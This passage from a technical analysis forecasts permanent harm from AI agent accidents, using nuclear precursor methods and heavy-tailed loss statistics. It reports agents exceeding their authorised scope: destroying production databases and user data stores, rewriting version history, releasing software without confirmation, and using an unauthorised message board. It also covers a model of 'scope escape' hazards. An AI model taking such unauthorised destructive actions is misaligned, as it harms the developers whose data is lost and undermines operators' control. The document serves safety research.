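Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between code and external systems, even with so few cases. The exact 95% interval for the external share is about 3% to 22%, while the upper limit for code is near 0.5%. But the labelling rules may have widened the gap. When damage affected several sites, the model recorded only the most serious one, and external systems counted as the most serious. The model also labelled site and severity together, so it may have rated some damage as hard to reverse partly because it was external.

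The overall share of 0.8% is not an estimate of q. Some of the 11 developers may have rebuilt what they lost, which would make their accidents recoverable. "Easily reversed" also means only that a quick repair was possible, not that anyone made it. Only 9.3% of all the episodes have a visible resolution in the logs.

### The 11 cases

According to Tang and colleagues, agents crossed explicit limits on what they were authorised to do in most of the 11 cases. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's version history and deleted work not yet committed to version control. A third downgraded core packages in a model-training environment.

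In one case they describe, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent changed the Terraform configuration for the service that stored their accounts. The developer later complained that the change had destroyed existing user data. An error message then showed that the agent's next changes would have deleted the account store again. The session included an accident that was hard to reverse and a near miss of the same kind. It resembles the DataTalks.Club deletion, except that in that case Amazon still had a snapshot.

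The labels provide less support for shared causes than the examples do, because two accidents with the same label may have little in common. The most common form of failure is violating an explicit constraint, at 38% of all episodes. It includes destructive commands that nobody authorised, but also an agent asking for confirmation after the developer has told it not to. The model attributed most of these violations to a failure to follow instructions, a category it used when it could find no more specific explanation. It could not determine a cause for 27% of all episodes.

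The model's severity labels are also unreliable. They matched an agreed human standard in 64 of 100 episodes. The two human experts had agreed with each other in only 71%, so the judgement is difficult for people too. Most of the model's errors probably concern the line between wasted effort and easily reversed damage, where GPT-5.4 and a second model disagreed most often. But a few errors at the severe end of the scale would matter more here. If 1% of the 1,361 cases labelled easily reversed were really hard to reverse, the group of 11 hard-to-reverse cases would grow to about 25.

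The accuracy test cannot rule this out, because at a rate of 11 in 16,118, a random sample of 100 episodes would usually contain no hard-to-reverse cases. The comparison with the second model, Claude Opus 4.8, is little more reassuring. In 500 sessions, both models put the share of hard-to-reverse episodes below 2%, but 2% would be almost 30 times the published share.

The study also leaves out failures that no developer objected to in the conversation. It misses mild cases where the developer quietly reverted a bad edit, and any severe cases where the developer discovered the loss after the session had ended. Both omissions affect the ratio of mild to severe damage, and their sizes are unknown. The difference between sites is probably more robust, because only a strong bias towards particular combinations of site and severity would produce a difference this large.

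### Which recovered accidents are informative

The first premise is most plausible for accidents where only a backup kept the same action from causing permanent harm. PocketOS would have lost three months of records in the deletion if Railway had kept no recent copy, whereas a worker's sprained ankle could not have become an explosion. The agent had finished its part in the accident before anyone knew whether a copy existed. In such cases, the recovered accident has the same cause as the permanent one would have had, and the evidence for this is how the accident happened, not a ratio of mild to severe accidents.

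An analyst can apply this test by asking what would have happened in a recovered accident without the backup. Deleted databases, overwritten files and lost uncommitted work that a harness happened to have copied usually pass. A bug that a programmer fixes by rewriting a line fails, because the repair did not depend on a backup. Broken builds and similar faults probably account for much of the easily reversed damage in the coding sessions, so counting all 1,361 episodes as relevant would repeat BP's mistake with slips and falls.

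Accidents that pass the test may still differ in cause from unrecoverable ones, because the presence of a backup may be related to how the accident happened. People may let an agent work with fewer checks when they know they can restore their files. Accidents with backups would then include more mistakes that a person would otherwise have stopped. The action must also affect the same things. A command that deletes a database and its backups is a different accident from one that deletes only the database, even if the agent's mistaken belief was the same. Some accidents that pass also came much closer to permanent loss than others, so a forecaster has to weight each class of accident separately.

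External effects have to be classified one by one. Deleting an online account store destroys data that a backup could restore. A premature software release is more like an email, because the developer can fully withdraw it only before anyone downloads it. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly users act rather than on whether a backup exists. Past premature releases can help forecast others if the analyst knows how soon people usually download a new release.

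## How likely each recovered accident was to become permanent

A plain count of recovered accidents gives them all equal weight, even though some came much closer than others to being permanent. An agent that deletes a database with three independent backups is unlikely to cause permanent loss, but the same deletion may come very close to it if the only other copy is one the owner has never heard of. Nuclear regulators faced the same problem with reactor faults that operators brought under control, so they estimated the probability that each fault would have ended in a damaged core.

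### The precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged a reactor core. Analysts reviewed about 19,400 US plant reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors, meaning events that could be part of a chain leading to severe core damage (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

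The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the current procedure. An analyst starts with a risk model of the plant, which lists the sequences of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each failure. The analyst then marks whatever failed during the event as failed in the model and leaves whatever worked at its usual probability of failing. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that core damage would follow an event like this one. The first calculation leaves out anything the crew could do to recover from the failures. The analyst then adds the repairs and workarounds that were available.

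Some precursors involve no emergency. If a backup generator fails its monthly test, it may have been unable to start since it last passed. The analyst then calculates how much this raised the probability of core damage over that month.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if the probability, or the increase, is at least one in a million, important if it is at least one in 10,000, and significant if it is at least one in 1,000. The threshold for emergencies can be higher, because the event must also be more dangerous than certain standard losses of cooling at the same plant. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 was not a precursor because its conditional probability, 6 in a million, was below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million.

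According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants submitted 165 reports in 2024, and the first screening removed 141 of them before a full analysis. Nine of the remaining 24 were precursors, and an inspection found a tenth precursor that no plant had reported. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The average risk of those two was about 67 times the average risk of the other 72.

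### Davis-Besse, June 1985

On 9 June 1985 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was running at 90% power when it shut down automatically. One of its main feedwater pumps had stopped and the other was unavailable. Feedwater carries heat away from the reactor, which keeps producing heat after a shutdown. The operators turned to the emergency supply but mistakenly cut it off from both steam generators. A pressure relief valve then opened three times and did not close at the right pressure. The operators shut the valves that block that line, restored the emergency feedwater at the equipment itself, and used an injection pump to help control the pressure.

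The core was undamaged. The NRC gives the event a conditional core damage probability of 1 in 100, ten times its threshold for a significant precursor.

A simplified calculation shows how analysts get such a number. The analyst takes the loss of feedwater and the operators' error as given, because they happened. Suppose crews in this position fail to restore the emergency supply 10% of the time, and the remaining ways of cooling the core then fail 10% of the time. Core damage requires both failures, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Both 10% figures are invented, and a real analysis adds up the probabilities of many such sequences.

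The same rule applies to the PocketOS deletion. The agent deleted the volume and put the customer's own backups out of reach, so both count as failed. The chance of permanent loss is then the chance that Railway's other copy would have been missing, unusable or available too late. If that chance was 1%, similar deletions would rarely be permanent, but if it was 50%, about half of them would be. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer was told that a deleted volume was gone for good, which is a reason not to assume the lower figure, but only Railway has the records needed to determine the actual chance.

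### Problems with adding the probabilities

Analysts estimate an accident rate from precursors by adding up their conditional probabilities and dividing by the years of reactor operation. This gave 2.3 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, and 0.16 for 1980 and 1981. Sattison attributes the lower figure to more reliable systems and added protection after Three Mile Island, among other things. He also warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's reports, because the selection rules and risk models changed often.

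The sum can be too high because the same expected accident can be counted twice. Suppose a plant loses outside power once a year, and its backup generator is out of order 1% of the time. In ten years the expected number of power losses without a working generator is 0.1. An analyst can get this figure by scoring each of the ten power losses at 1%, or by scoring each period when the generator was out of order by the chance of losing power during it. Adding both sets of precursors gives 0.2, twice the right answer. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the simple sum with three alternative estimators. Its discussion of the sum's upward bias is purely theoretical, because nobody knows the true accident rate.

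Analysts also overcount if they score accidents that happened at 1 and near accidents at their conditional probabilities. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues object in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018) that the NRC gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1. The relief valve that stuck open there could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage.

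Other errors make the estimate too low. A risk model can only score the sequences it contains, and Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models missed 30% of US precursors between 2000 and 2010. Analysts also often assume that a safety system is as likely to be unavailable when trouble starts as at any other moment. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that this assumption holds only in special circumstances and that relying on it makes core damage look rarer than it is.

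The historical record provides a rough check on estimates made from precursors. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10. Their estimate from US precursors since 1980 is around 1 per 10,000. The two figures cover different reactors, and three of the five accidents happened in the same event at Fukushima, so the comparison can rule out little more than an error of several orders of magnitude. Forecasters of agent accidents don't yet have even a record this limited to check their estimates against.

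### What each recovered accident implies

An analyst can apply the precursor method to AI agents if they can sort recovered accidents into classes and estimate the probability q that an accident in each class becomes permanent. Of N accidents in a class, on average qN end in permanent loss and (1 − q)N end in recovery, so there are q/(1 − q) permanent losses for every recovered accident.

When q is small, q/(1 − q) is almost the same as q, so the NRC can add conditional probabilities directly for most precursors. The difference matters when q is large. At q = 0.5 each recovered accident implies one permanent loss, and at q = 0.9 it implies nine.

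In an invented record of 200 recovered database deletions, the owner had independent backups in 190 cases, and q is 0.005 for each. In the other 10, the backups were on the deleted volume, so recovery depended on a copy held by the provider, and q is 0.3 for each.

| Class | Recovered cases | q | Permanent losses per recovered case | Implied permanent losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent backups | 190 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.95 |
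| Backups on the same volume | 10 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 4.29 |
| Both | 200 | | | 5.24 |

The 10 cases with poor backups are 5% of the record but account for 82% of the implied losses. If the 200 accidents came from two million sessions, the forecast would be about 2.6 permanent losses per million sessions.

The analyst has to apply the formula to each class separately and then add the results. Averaging q over all 200 cases first gives 0.01975, and applying the formula to that average gives 4.03 losses instead of 5.24. The average is too low because dangerous accidents are less likely to end in recovery, so they are under-represented among recovered cases. The same error occurs within a class if q varies widely among its members. For example, "Backups on the same volume" may be too broad a class if some providers keep a second copy and others don't.

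Most of the uncertainty also comes from the small class. The total would fall to 3.5 if that class's q were 0.2 and rise to about 11 if it were 0.5. Doubling q for the 190 safer cases would add only about one loss.

The 5.24 estimates all permanent losses over the same period, including any the analyst already knows about, so adding known losses to it would repeat the Three Mile Island error. For example, if 100 accidents each have q = 0.3, 30 end in permanent loss on average. Someone who counts those 30 and then adds 0.3 for each of the 70 recovered accidents gets 51, which is 21 too many.

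Known losses are more useful as a check on the values of q. If q were 0.005 for 190 of the accidents and 0.3 for the other 10, the chance that all 200 would end in recovery is 0.995^190 × 0.7^10, or about 1%. A company with a complete record of these 200 accidents and no permanent losses should suspect that its values of q are too high. A public collection of incidents can't support the same check, because permanent losses may be missing from it.

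### Accidents that leave no recovered cases

If every accident in a class is permanent (q = 1), as when the wrong client reads a confidential message, the number of recovered accidents is (1 − q)N = 0, however large N is. The formula then adds nothing to the forecast for that class, even though the class might be the largest source of permanent harm.

The method is unreliable even slightly below that limit. Suppose a class has q = 0.99 and 100 accidents occur. There is a 37% chance that none is recovered, which makes the estimate of permanent accidents zero. If exactly one is recovered, the estimate is 99, which is correct. If two are, it is 198. Even a forecaster who knows q exactly can't use recovered cases for such a class, and has to count something that comes before the harm, such as harmful actions the agent attempted and the harness blocked.

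### Attempts, effects and recovery

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, October 2026) presents a model that connects blocked attempts with actual effects. The model treats an agent's run as a series of up to K attempts. The run ends if the agent completes the task within its limits, or if it stops safely by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a person. It also ends if an action takes effect outside what the operator allowed, which Bouke calls a scope escape. If the agent tries such an action and the environment blocks it, the run continues.

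Each ending has a hazard rate, the chance that it happens at the next attempt given that the run has not yet ended. The escape hazard e is the product of two chances:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, and b is the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. For the emptied customer table, a is the chance that the agent tries to empty it, and b is the chance that its credentials permit this and nobody refuses approval. Accidents and escapes overlap, but an agent can also cause an accident without escaping, for example by overwriting the wrong file in a folder it has permission to edit. For such accidents, a would be the chance that the agent attempts the harmful action, whether or not it was in scope.

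Let s be the hazard of completing the task, g the hazard of stopping safely, and h = s + g + e their total. (Bouke adds a further hazard for a monitor that can end the run.) An escape can happen at attempt t only if the run has survived the attempts before it. The probability of an escape within K attempts is therefore the sum, from t = 1 to K, of

e_t × (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_(t−1))

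If the hazards stay constant, this simplifies to

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose the agent never stops safely, and each attempt has a 1% chance of ending in an escape and a 1% chance of finishing the task. Then h = 0.02, and the probability of an escape within 10 attempts is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^10), or about 9%. If both chances are 10%, the probability is about 45%. The ratio of escapes to completions is the same in both cases, but the second agent's runs end much sooner. If an evaluation reports only the share of runs with an escape, readers therefore can't work out the hazard per attempt or apply the result to longer runs without further assumptions.

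Safe stopping matters most when the agent can't complete the task. With s = 0 and no budget limit, the probability of an eventual escape is e/(e + g), which is 50% if the agent is as likely to stop as to escape and 100% if it never stops. Bouke gives an indication of how strongly impossible tasks can affect behaviour. In one OpenAI evaluation, agents used an improvised, unauthorised message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

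Bouke's model ends when the effect occurs and leaves any later repair outside. Adding recovery as a third factor, which is an extension and not part of Bouke's paper, gives the hazard of permanent loss:

u = a × b × q

If q is the same at every attempt, the probability of a permanent loss within K attempts is q × F(K). For the agent with a 9% chance of an escape, that probability is about 1 in 2,200 when q = 0.005 and about 1 in 36 when q = 0.3. The two cases differ only in their backups.

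The product is exact only if each factor is conditional on the ones before it. An analyst who takes a, b and q from separate sources can misestimate the product. The same weakness may raise more than one of them, as the access token at PocketOS did. Suppose half of all companies grant narrow permissions, with b = 0.1 and q = 0.01, and half grant broad ones, with b = 0.9 and q = 0.5. Multiplying the average b by the average q gives 0.1275, but the average of the products is 0.2255, nearly 1.8 times as high.

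The extension also keeps the simplifying assumption in Bouke's model that a run ends at its first escape. A real agent may carry on and delete the backup next, so the value of q for the first deletion depends on whether the agent or someone else stops the run before that.

### The audit of incidents and evaluations

Bouke checked whether existing evidence is good enough to estimate these hazards. The audit covers 22 incident reports and 102 multi-step agent evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. Twelve of the incidents happened during evaluations, six in internal tests, and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. Only one, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, happened in ordinary use.

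In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's action had an effect outside the permitted scope. The reports don't include how many out-of-scope attempts came before it or how many of those the environment blocked. Without those counts, an analyst can't estimate a or b. If every report describes a successful attempt, the reports will look the same whether one attempt in two succeeds or one in a thousand.

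Thirteen reports describe an agent that carried on instead of stopping, and five don't mention stopping. A report should also include whether the agent was able to stop. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration prevented the command from working, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. An observer who saw only the outcome would conclude that the agent was unwilling to stop.

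Evaluations could record every attempt, but most publish too little. The main gaps are these:

- Only 23 of the 102 distinguish a blocked attempt from one that took effect, and only 11 of those score the difference.
- Only 26 treat safe stopping as an outcome in its own right, and 20 of those also record escapes or violations of the task's specification.
- In 79, a run that used up its budget is not separated from a run that failed. An agent that ran out of attempts might have escaped on the next one, so an analyst has to know how many runs were still going at each step.
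- Only 26 release step-by-step records, and six of those do so only in part.

No evaluation met every condition. The closest was a study of 840 runs. It recorded attempted and completed violations separately and distinguished runs that exhausted their budgets from runs that failed, but it had no category for stopping safely. The evaluations also count attempts in 17 units, from tool calls to minutes, so their hazards would often not be comparable even if the data were complete.

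The individual counts are approximate. A second extractor, who hadn't seen the first set of answers, agreed with them on what counted as one attempt in only half of a sample of 30 evaluations. Bouke then rechecked the 50 evaluations that mattered most for the verdicts. Even if every doubtful answer were resolved in the evaluations' favour, none would have complete data.

The value of b varies a good deal across evaluations that record both attempts and effects. In a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley that Bouke re-analyses, one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so about half of the runs with an attempt also had an effect. In another evaluation, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, or 13% of the runs with an attempt. These figures are not quite b, because they are for whole runs and b applies to a single attempt.

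The audit did not cover whether anyone repaired the effects, so it contains no evidence about q. Bouke's proposed standard for future records includes a field for detection and recovery after an escape. If developers filled it in, analysts could estimate all three factors from the same runs.

### Restore drills

A company can measure q without waiting for an accident by deliberately deleting a copy of a database and trying to restore it. Alexey Grigorev's nightly backup check at DataTalks.Club tests part of this. A fuller drill would also test whether the agent's credentials can reach the backups, whether the restored records match a list made just before the deletion, and how long people take to notice the deletion. Detection time matters because q rises as backups expire.

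Showing that q is low takes many drills. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a company would need 598 drills with no failures to show with 95% confidence that q is at most 0.005. That is about 20 months of nightly tests. Repeated tests of one database mostly provide evidence about that database, so a forecast for many companies would need drills at many of them.

High values of q are easier to establish, but a handful of drills is still not enough. If 3 of 10 drills fail, the exact 95% interval for q runs from about 7% to 65%. For the 10 recovered deletions with backups on the same volume, that range implies 0.7 to 19 permanent losses. If 30 of 100 drills fail, the interval narrows to between 21% and 40%, which implies 2.7 to 6.7 losses. In the invented example, the worst-protected systems contribute most of the total and most of its uncertainty, which suggests testing them first.

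When a company has only a few drills of each kind, it could use data from similar systems. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) proposes a statistical framework for doing this with precursors and demonstrates it on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig accident. For backups, a hierarchical model would treat each company's q as a draw from a common distribution. A company with three drills would then get an estimate closer to the average than its own results alone would suggest, which helps only if the companies are similar.

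Drills at random times can miss the moments when backups are most likely to be absent, which is the same timing problem as in the nuclear estimates. Suppose a company spends 5% of its time on database migrations and lacks a usable backup only during a fifth of that time. Random drills would then fail 1% of the time. But if half of the agent's accidental deletions happen during migrations, because that is when people ask it to change databases, q is 10%. So drills should take place under the conditions in which agents do risky work.

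A failed drill is also evidence about the period before it. Suppose a company has two accidental deletions a year, normally with q = 0.005, and discovers that its backups have been unusable for 30 days. If any deletion during that period would have been permanent, the fault added about 0.16 expected permanent losses, about as many as in 16 normal years. This risk counts even if no agent deleted anything in those 30 days. However, adding the 0.16 to an estimate from recovered accidents would count the same risk twice if the q in that estimate already allows for broken backups.

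### Replayed incidents

Drills start from a deletion, so they provide no information about how often agents would cause one, but replays of known accidents provide some. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* covers 96 reported incidents in 108 offline test environments. All but two have at least one control. The matched control keeps the task and removes only the hazard identified as the cause in the incident report.

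In the replay of the Replit accident, the agent must fix a bug in a demonstration application. The project's tests use the same database as the live site and recreate a table that holds 1,206 records, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes the live data. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the explanation that the shared database caused the loss.

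Across the 108 environments, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. Sixty of the environments include an attacker. In the 48 that don't, which are closer to accidents as defined here, the models caused harm in 20% to 31% of incident sessions. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions in the 63 environments where the test worked, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models in the same environments.

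The study reports reproducing the harm in 89% of the environments, but that figure is higher than the share in which current models caused harm. The five current models caused no harm in 51 environments. Older or weaker models then caused the harm in 23 of those, including a mistaken wallet transfer of $441,000, and the harm occurred in 16 more after changes such as allowing the agent more turns. Results for single incidents also depend on who builds the test. When another AI model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the overall harm rates were similar (11 of 30 sessions against 11 of 33), but the two versions gave the same result on whether the harm recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents.

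These rates apply to agents that researchers placed in front of a known hazard. They correspond to a × b over a whole session in that situation, so a forecaster would still need to know how often such situations arise in ordinary work. The rates also leave out q, because a program checks for harm by inspecting the files and databases at the end of each session. In the Replit replay, it counts the wiped records as harm whether or not a real company could have restored them.

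Researchers could add a recovery stage by giving each environment the backups that the original victim had and asking a person or a second agent to restore the data. Rerunning the whole set on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47, so the agents' part would be cheap, though paying people to attempt repairs would cost more. Outsiders often don't know which backups existed, which is a harder problem than cost. A replay of the PocketOS deletion, for example, would have to include Railway's internal copies, and its result would depend on what the researchers assumed about them. Railway could estimate q for that class much better by looking up how many deleted volumes it has tried to restore and how many it got back.

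## What small losses reveal about large ones

The precursor method counts every permanent loss as one event, whether the agent destroys a folder of notes or a company's accounts. An insurer also needs to know how large the losses could be. Small losses are common enough to measure, so analysts often fit a curve to them and extend it to sizes that nobody has recorded.

### Heavy tails

The survival function S(x) gives the chance that a loss is larger than x. If one loss in ten exceeds $50,000, then S($50,000) = 0.1. The chance of a very large loss depends on how quickly S(x) falls as x increases.

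Under an exponential distribution with a mean of $10,000, about one loss in 22,000 exceeds $100,000 and one in 485 million exceeds $200,000. Under a power law, the chance S(x) that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α), so each doubling of x divides that chance by 2^α. If α is 1.25, losses above $100,000 are only 2.4 times as common as losses above $200,000. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning very large losses are far more common than under a normal or exponential distribution.

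The average of a heavy-tailed sample is often below the true mean. Suppose losses start at $10,000 and follow a power law with α = 1.25. The median loss is about $17,000, but the true mean is $50,000, and 35% of that mean comes from the largest 0.5% of losses, those above about $690,000. A record of 200 losses has a 37% chance of containing none that large, and such records average about $33,000. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the sample average never settles because new largest losses keep pushing it up.

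### The generalized Pareto distribution

Small losses may follow a different curve from large ones, so analysts usually choose a threshold and fit only the losses above it. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved the theorem that justifies this. Under the theorem, the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises towards the largest possible loss (Einmahl, Fils-Villetard and Guillou, 2008, *Statistics of extremes under random censoring*). The theorem covers most standard distributions, including the normal, the exponential and the power law, so an analyst doesn't need to know which of them produced the data.

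For a loss X that exceeds the threshold u, the formula is:

P(X > x | X > u) = [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ, in dollars, sets how far losses typically exceed the threshold. The tail shape ξ (xi) sets how slowly the chance of larger losses declines. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential curve. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum size. If ξ is positive, the curve behaves like a power law at large sizes, with α = 1/ξ, and the mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1.

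The theorem describes a limit and does not specify a threshold for a particular data set. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that may follow a different curve, while a high one leaves few losses to fit. Analysts often try several thresholds and check that the estimate of ξ stays about the same. The basic version of the method assumes that the losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

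### An example with 200 losses

Suppose two million agent sessions produced 200 losses above a threshold of $10,000, and a fit to those losses gives a scale of $10,000 and a tail shape ξ of 0.8. With n losses, the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, which here is 1.8/√200, or about 0.13. The 95% interval for ξ therefore runs from about 0.55 to 1.05.

Subtracting the threshold from $10 million and dividing by the scale gives 999. The chance that one of these losses exceeds $10 million is then (1 + 0.8 × 999)^(−1.25), which is about 800^(−1.25), or about 1 in 4,300. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of the interval.

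| Tail shape | Chance that a loss above $10,000 exceeds $10 million | Sessions per loss above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1 in 96,000 | 960 million |
| 0.80 | 1 in 4,300 | 43 million |
| 1.05 | 1 in 750 | 7.5 million |

The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of nearly 130, although both are compatible with the same 200 losses. At the upper end, the average loss is infinite. Errors in the scale matter much less, since doubling the scale would multiply the chance by only 2.4. Halving the standard error of the shape would take 800 losses instead of 200.

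A $10 million loss is hard to forecast partly because it is probably several times the largest of the 200 losses on record. At the central estimate, only one loss in 200 exceeds about $860,000. The interval is also valid only if the generalized Pareto curve still holds at $10 million, which can't be confirmed from the 200 losses.

### Recovered accidents as censored losses

The example treats every recorded loss as complete, but recovery cuts a loss short. The losses from the PocketOS deletion stopped growing when Railway restored the database about three days later, so they are a lower limit on what the same deletion would have cost if no copy had survived. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a medical study ends while some patients are still alive and researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long.

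Let X be the loss an accident would cause without recovery, and C the loss at which recovery would stop it. The recorded loss is the smaller of the two. Suppose X and C both have heavy tails, with shapes ξ₁ and ξ₂. Einmahl and colleagues show that if an analyst fits the recorded losses without accounting for recovery, the estimate of ξ₁ approaches ξ₁ξ₂/(ξ₁ + ξ₂), which is always less than ξ₁.

If both shapes are 0.8, the estimate approaches 0.4 as data accumulates, so more data would not correct the error. With the same threshold and scale as before, an estimate of 0.4 puts the chance of exceeding $10 million at 1 in 3.2 million instead of 1 in 4,300, which is about 750 times too low.

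The correction is to divide the estimated shape by the share of the largest recorded losses that are complete. Here that share is one half, and 0.4/0.5 gives the correct 0.8. Einmahl and colleagues apply this to 2,754 Australian men diagnosed with AIDS before July 1991, of whom 1,708 had died by the end of observation. They estimated the survival time that one patient in 1,000 would exceed, and allowing for censoring changed that estimate by about 10 years. The correction also makes the estimate less precise. If half of the largest losses are censored, an analyst using one common estimator needs twice as many of them to get the same standard error as without censoring.

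The bigger problem for agent accidents is that an analyst with only recovered cases can't use the correction, because it divides by the share of complete losses, which is then zero. To make the estimate, the analyst therefore needs a few large accidents that nobody repaired, however many recovered ones are available.

The correction also assumes that X and C are independent, meaning that recovery is no more likely to cut short a large loss than a small one. That is doubtful for agent accidents. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within minutes because his whole business was at stake, and few people would do the same for a lost folder. Even after similar accidents, one company may restore a database in ten minutes and another in three days, so a curve fitted to their costs partly reflects how fast companies make repairs.

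Insurers of cyber-attacks and computer failures face a similar distortion. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, describe insured losses as "clipped", because a policy pays only the part of a loss between its deductible and its limit. They instead measure an event's size by the number of organisations that filed claims. An analyst of agent accidents could likewise record how many files or database rows the agent deleted before anyone began a repair. That number is the same whether or not the repair succeeds, so the analyst could fit recovered and permanent cases together without censoring.

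### Size and permanence

Even a curve that perfectly predicted the size of losses would not forecast permanent harm, because a loss's size does not determine whether it can be recovered. OpenClaw permanently deleted only 200 emails, while PocketOS lost its whole production database and got it back.

To forecast permanent losses above size x, an analyst has to multiply S(x) by q(x), the share of losses above x that are permanent. If 2% of losses above $10 million were permanent, the 1 in 4,300 from the example would become about 1 in 210,000. Using one value of q for every size would be risky. If size means the final cost, q(x) probably rises with x, because a successful recovery keeps the cost down. If size means the number of records deleted, q(x) could fall, because companies with large databases may keep better backups.

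In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) score agents' actions for insurance using separate values for irreversibility and "blast radius", meaning how much an action could affect. The score multiplies irreversibility by a weighted sum of the other factors, so a fully reversible action scores zero however much it affects. A zero is reasonable for an agent that only reads files, but it would be too low for an action that takes a shop offline for a day, because the shop loses sales even if engineers can reverse every change.

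### Data breaches

Data breaches resemble agent accidents more than most recorded losses do, although many breaches involve attackers. Studies of breaches show how hard it is to identify the shape of the tail of a loss distribution.

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analysed 956 events from 2000 to 2008 in which organisations, mainly in the United States, lost control of personal records. The sizes of events above about 70,000 records followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1, which corresponds to a tail shape of about 1.4 and an infinite mean. The number of events rose steeply until July 2006, but their size distribution barely changed. It was also similar for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

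The size of the largest breaches increased somewhat faster than the size of the organisation. An organisation can't lose more records than it holds, and an agent can't lose more data than its credentials can reach. For a single company, that limit may be more informative than a curve fitted to losses across all organisations.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a different conclusion after testing more than 20 distributions on the full range of sizes of 2,253 American breaches. They rejected all of them, including the power law and the generalized Pareto, except the log-normal, under which the logarithm of the size follows a normal curve. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only above a high threshold. Edwards and colleagues also say that the tail of their log-normal curve is indistinguishable from the power law Maillart and Sornette found.

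The table compares the power law with the log-normal curve that Edwards and colleagues fitted to malicious breaches, and gives the factor by which the chance falls at each step. The two curves agree over the range that contains most of the large breaches and diverge beyond it.

| Increase in breach size (records) | Power law, α = 0.7 | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 1 million | 5.0 | 3.7 |
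| 1 million to 10 million | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 5.0 | 14 |

The chance of a breach falls by a factor of about 125 under the power law and about 700 under the log-normal as the size rises from a million records to a billion. The log-normal also has a finite mean. The choice of curve can therefore matter as much as the statistical error within either one, and the data do little to show which curve is right. Edwards and colleagues found that their own curve fitted poorly above a million records. They suggest this could be noise, a separate process behind large breaches, or a greater tendency to report them.

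They also tested their model by fitting it to breaches up to September 2014 and simulating the following year, when the health insurer Anthem lost 80 million records and the dating site Ashley Madison lost 37 million. The total number of records lost was within the model's 95% interval, but only 1.08% of the simulations included two breaches of those sizes.

About two thirds of the breaches with a known type were negligent, such as lost laptops or information posted by mistake. Negligent breaches resemble agent accidents more than malicious ones do. Their median size was 383 records, compared with 3,141 for malicious breaches, but the curve fitted to their sizes needed an extra skew towards large breaches. An analyst who fitted a curve to the malicious breaches and applied it to the negligent ones would therefore be using the wrong curve, even though both kinds expose records.

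Henderson and colleagues use small events to forecast catastrophes directly. From insurance claims for 2020 to 2024, they identified more than 150 events that affected several organisations at once. Four of these, including a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, caused economic losses of around a billion dollars or more. The number of victims fits a power law with α = 0.74, so events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. A log-normal fits about as well, but they chose the power law because they wanted a worst case.

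The model forecasts one event 100 times the size of the largest in the data every 206 years. Refitting it to 10,000 resampled versions of the data gave a standard deviation of 621 years for that figure. The model also implies one event ten times the size of the largest every 28 years. If the largest event in the claims data cost $1 billion, a list of past catastrophes contains nine that large since 1998. This mismatch does not refute the model, because most of the losses on that list date from before 2005 and victim counts match dollar losses only loosely.

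### Nuclear accidents

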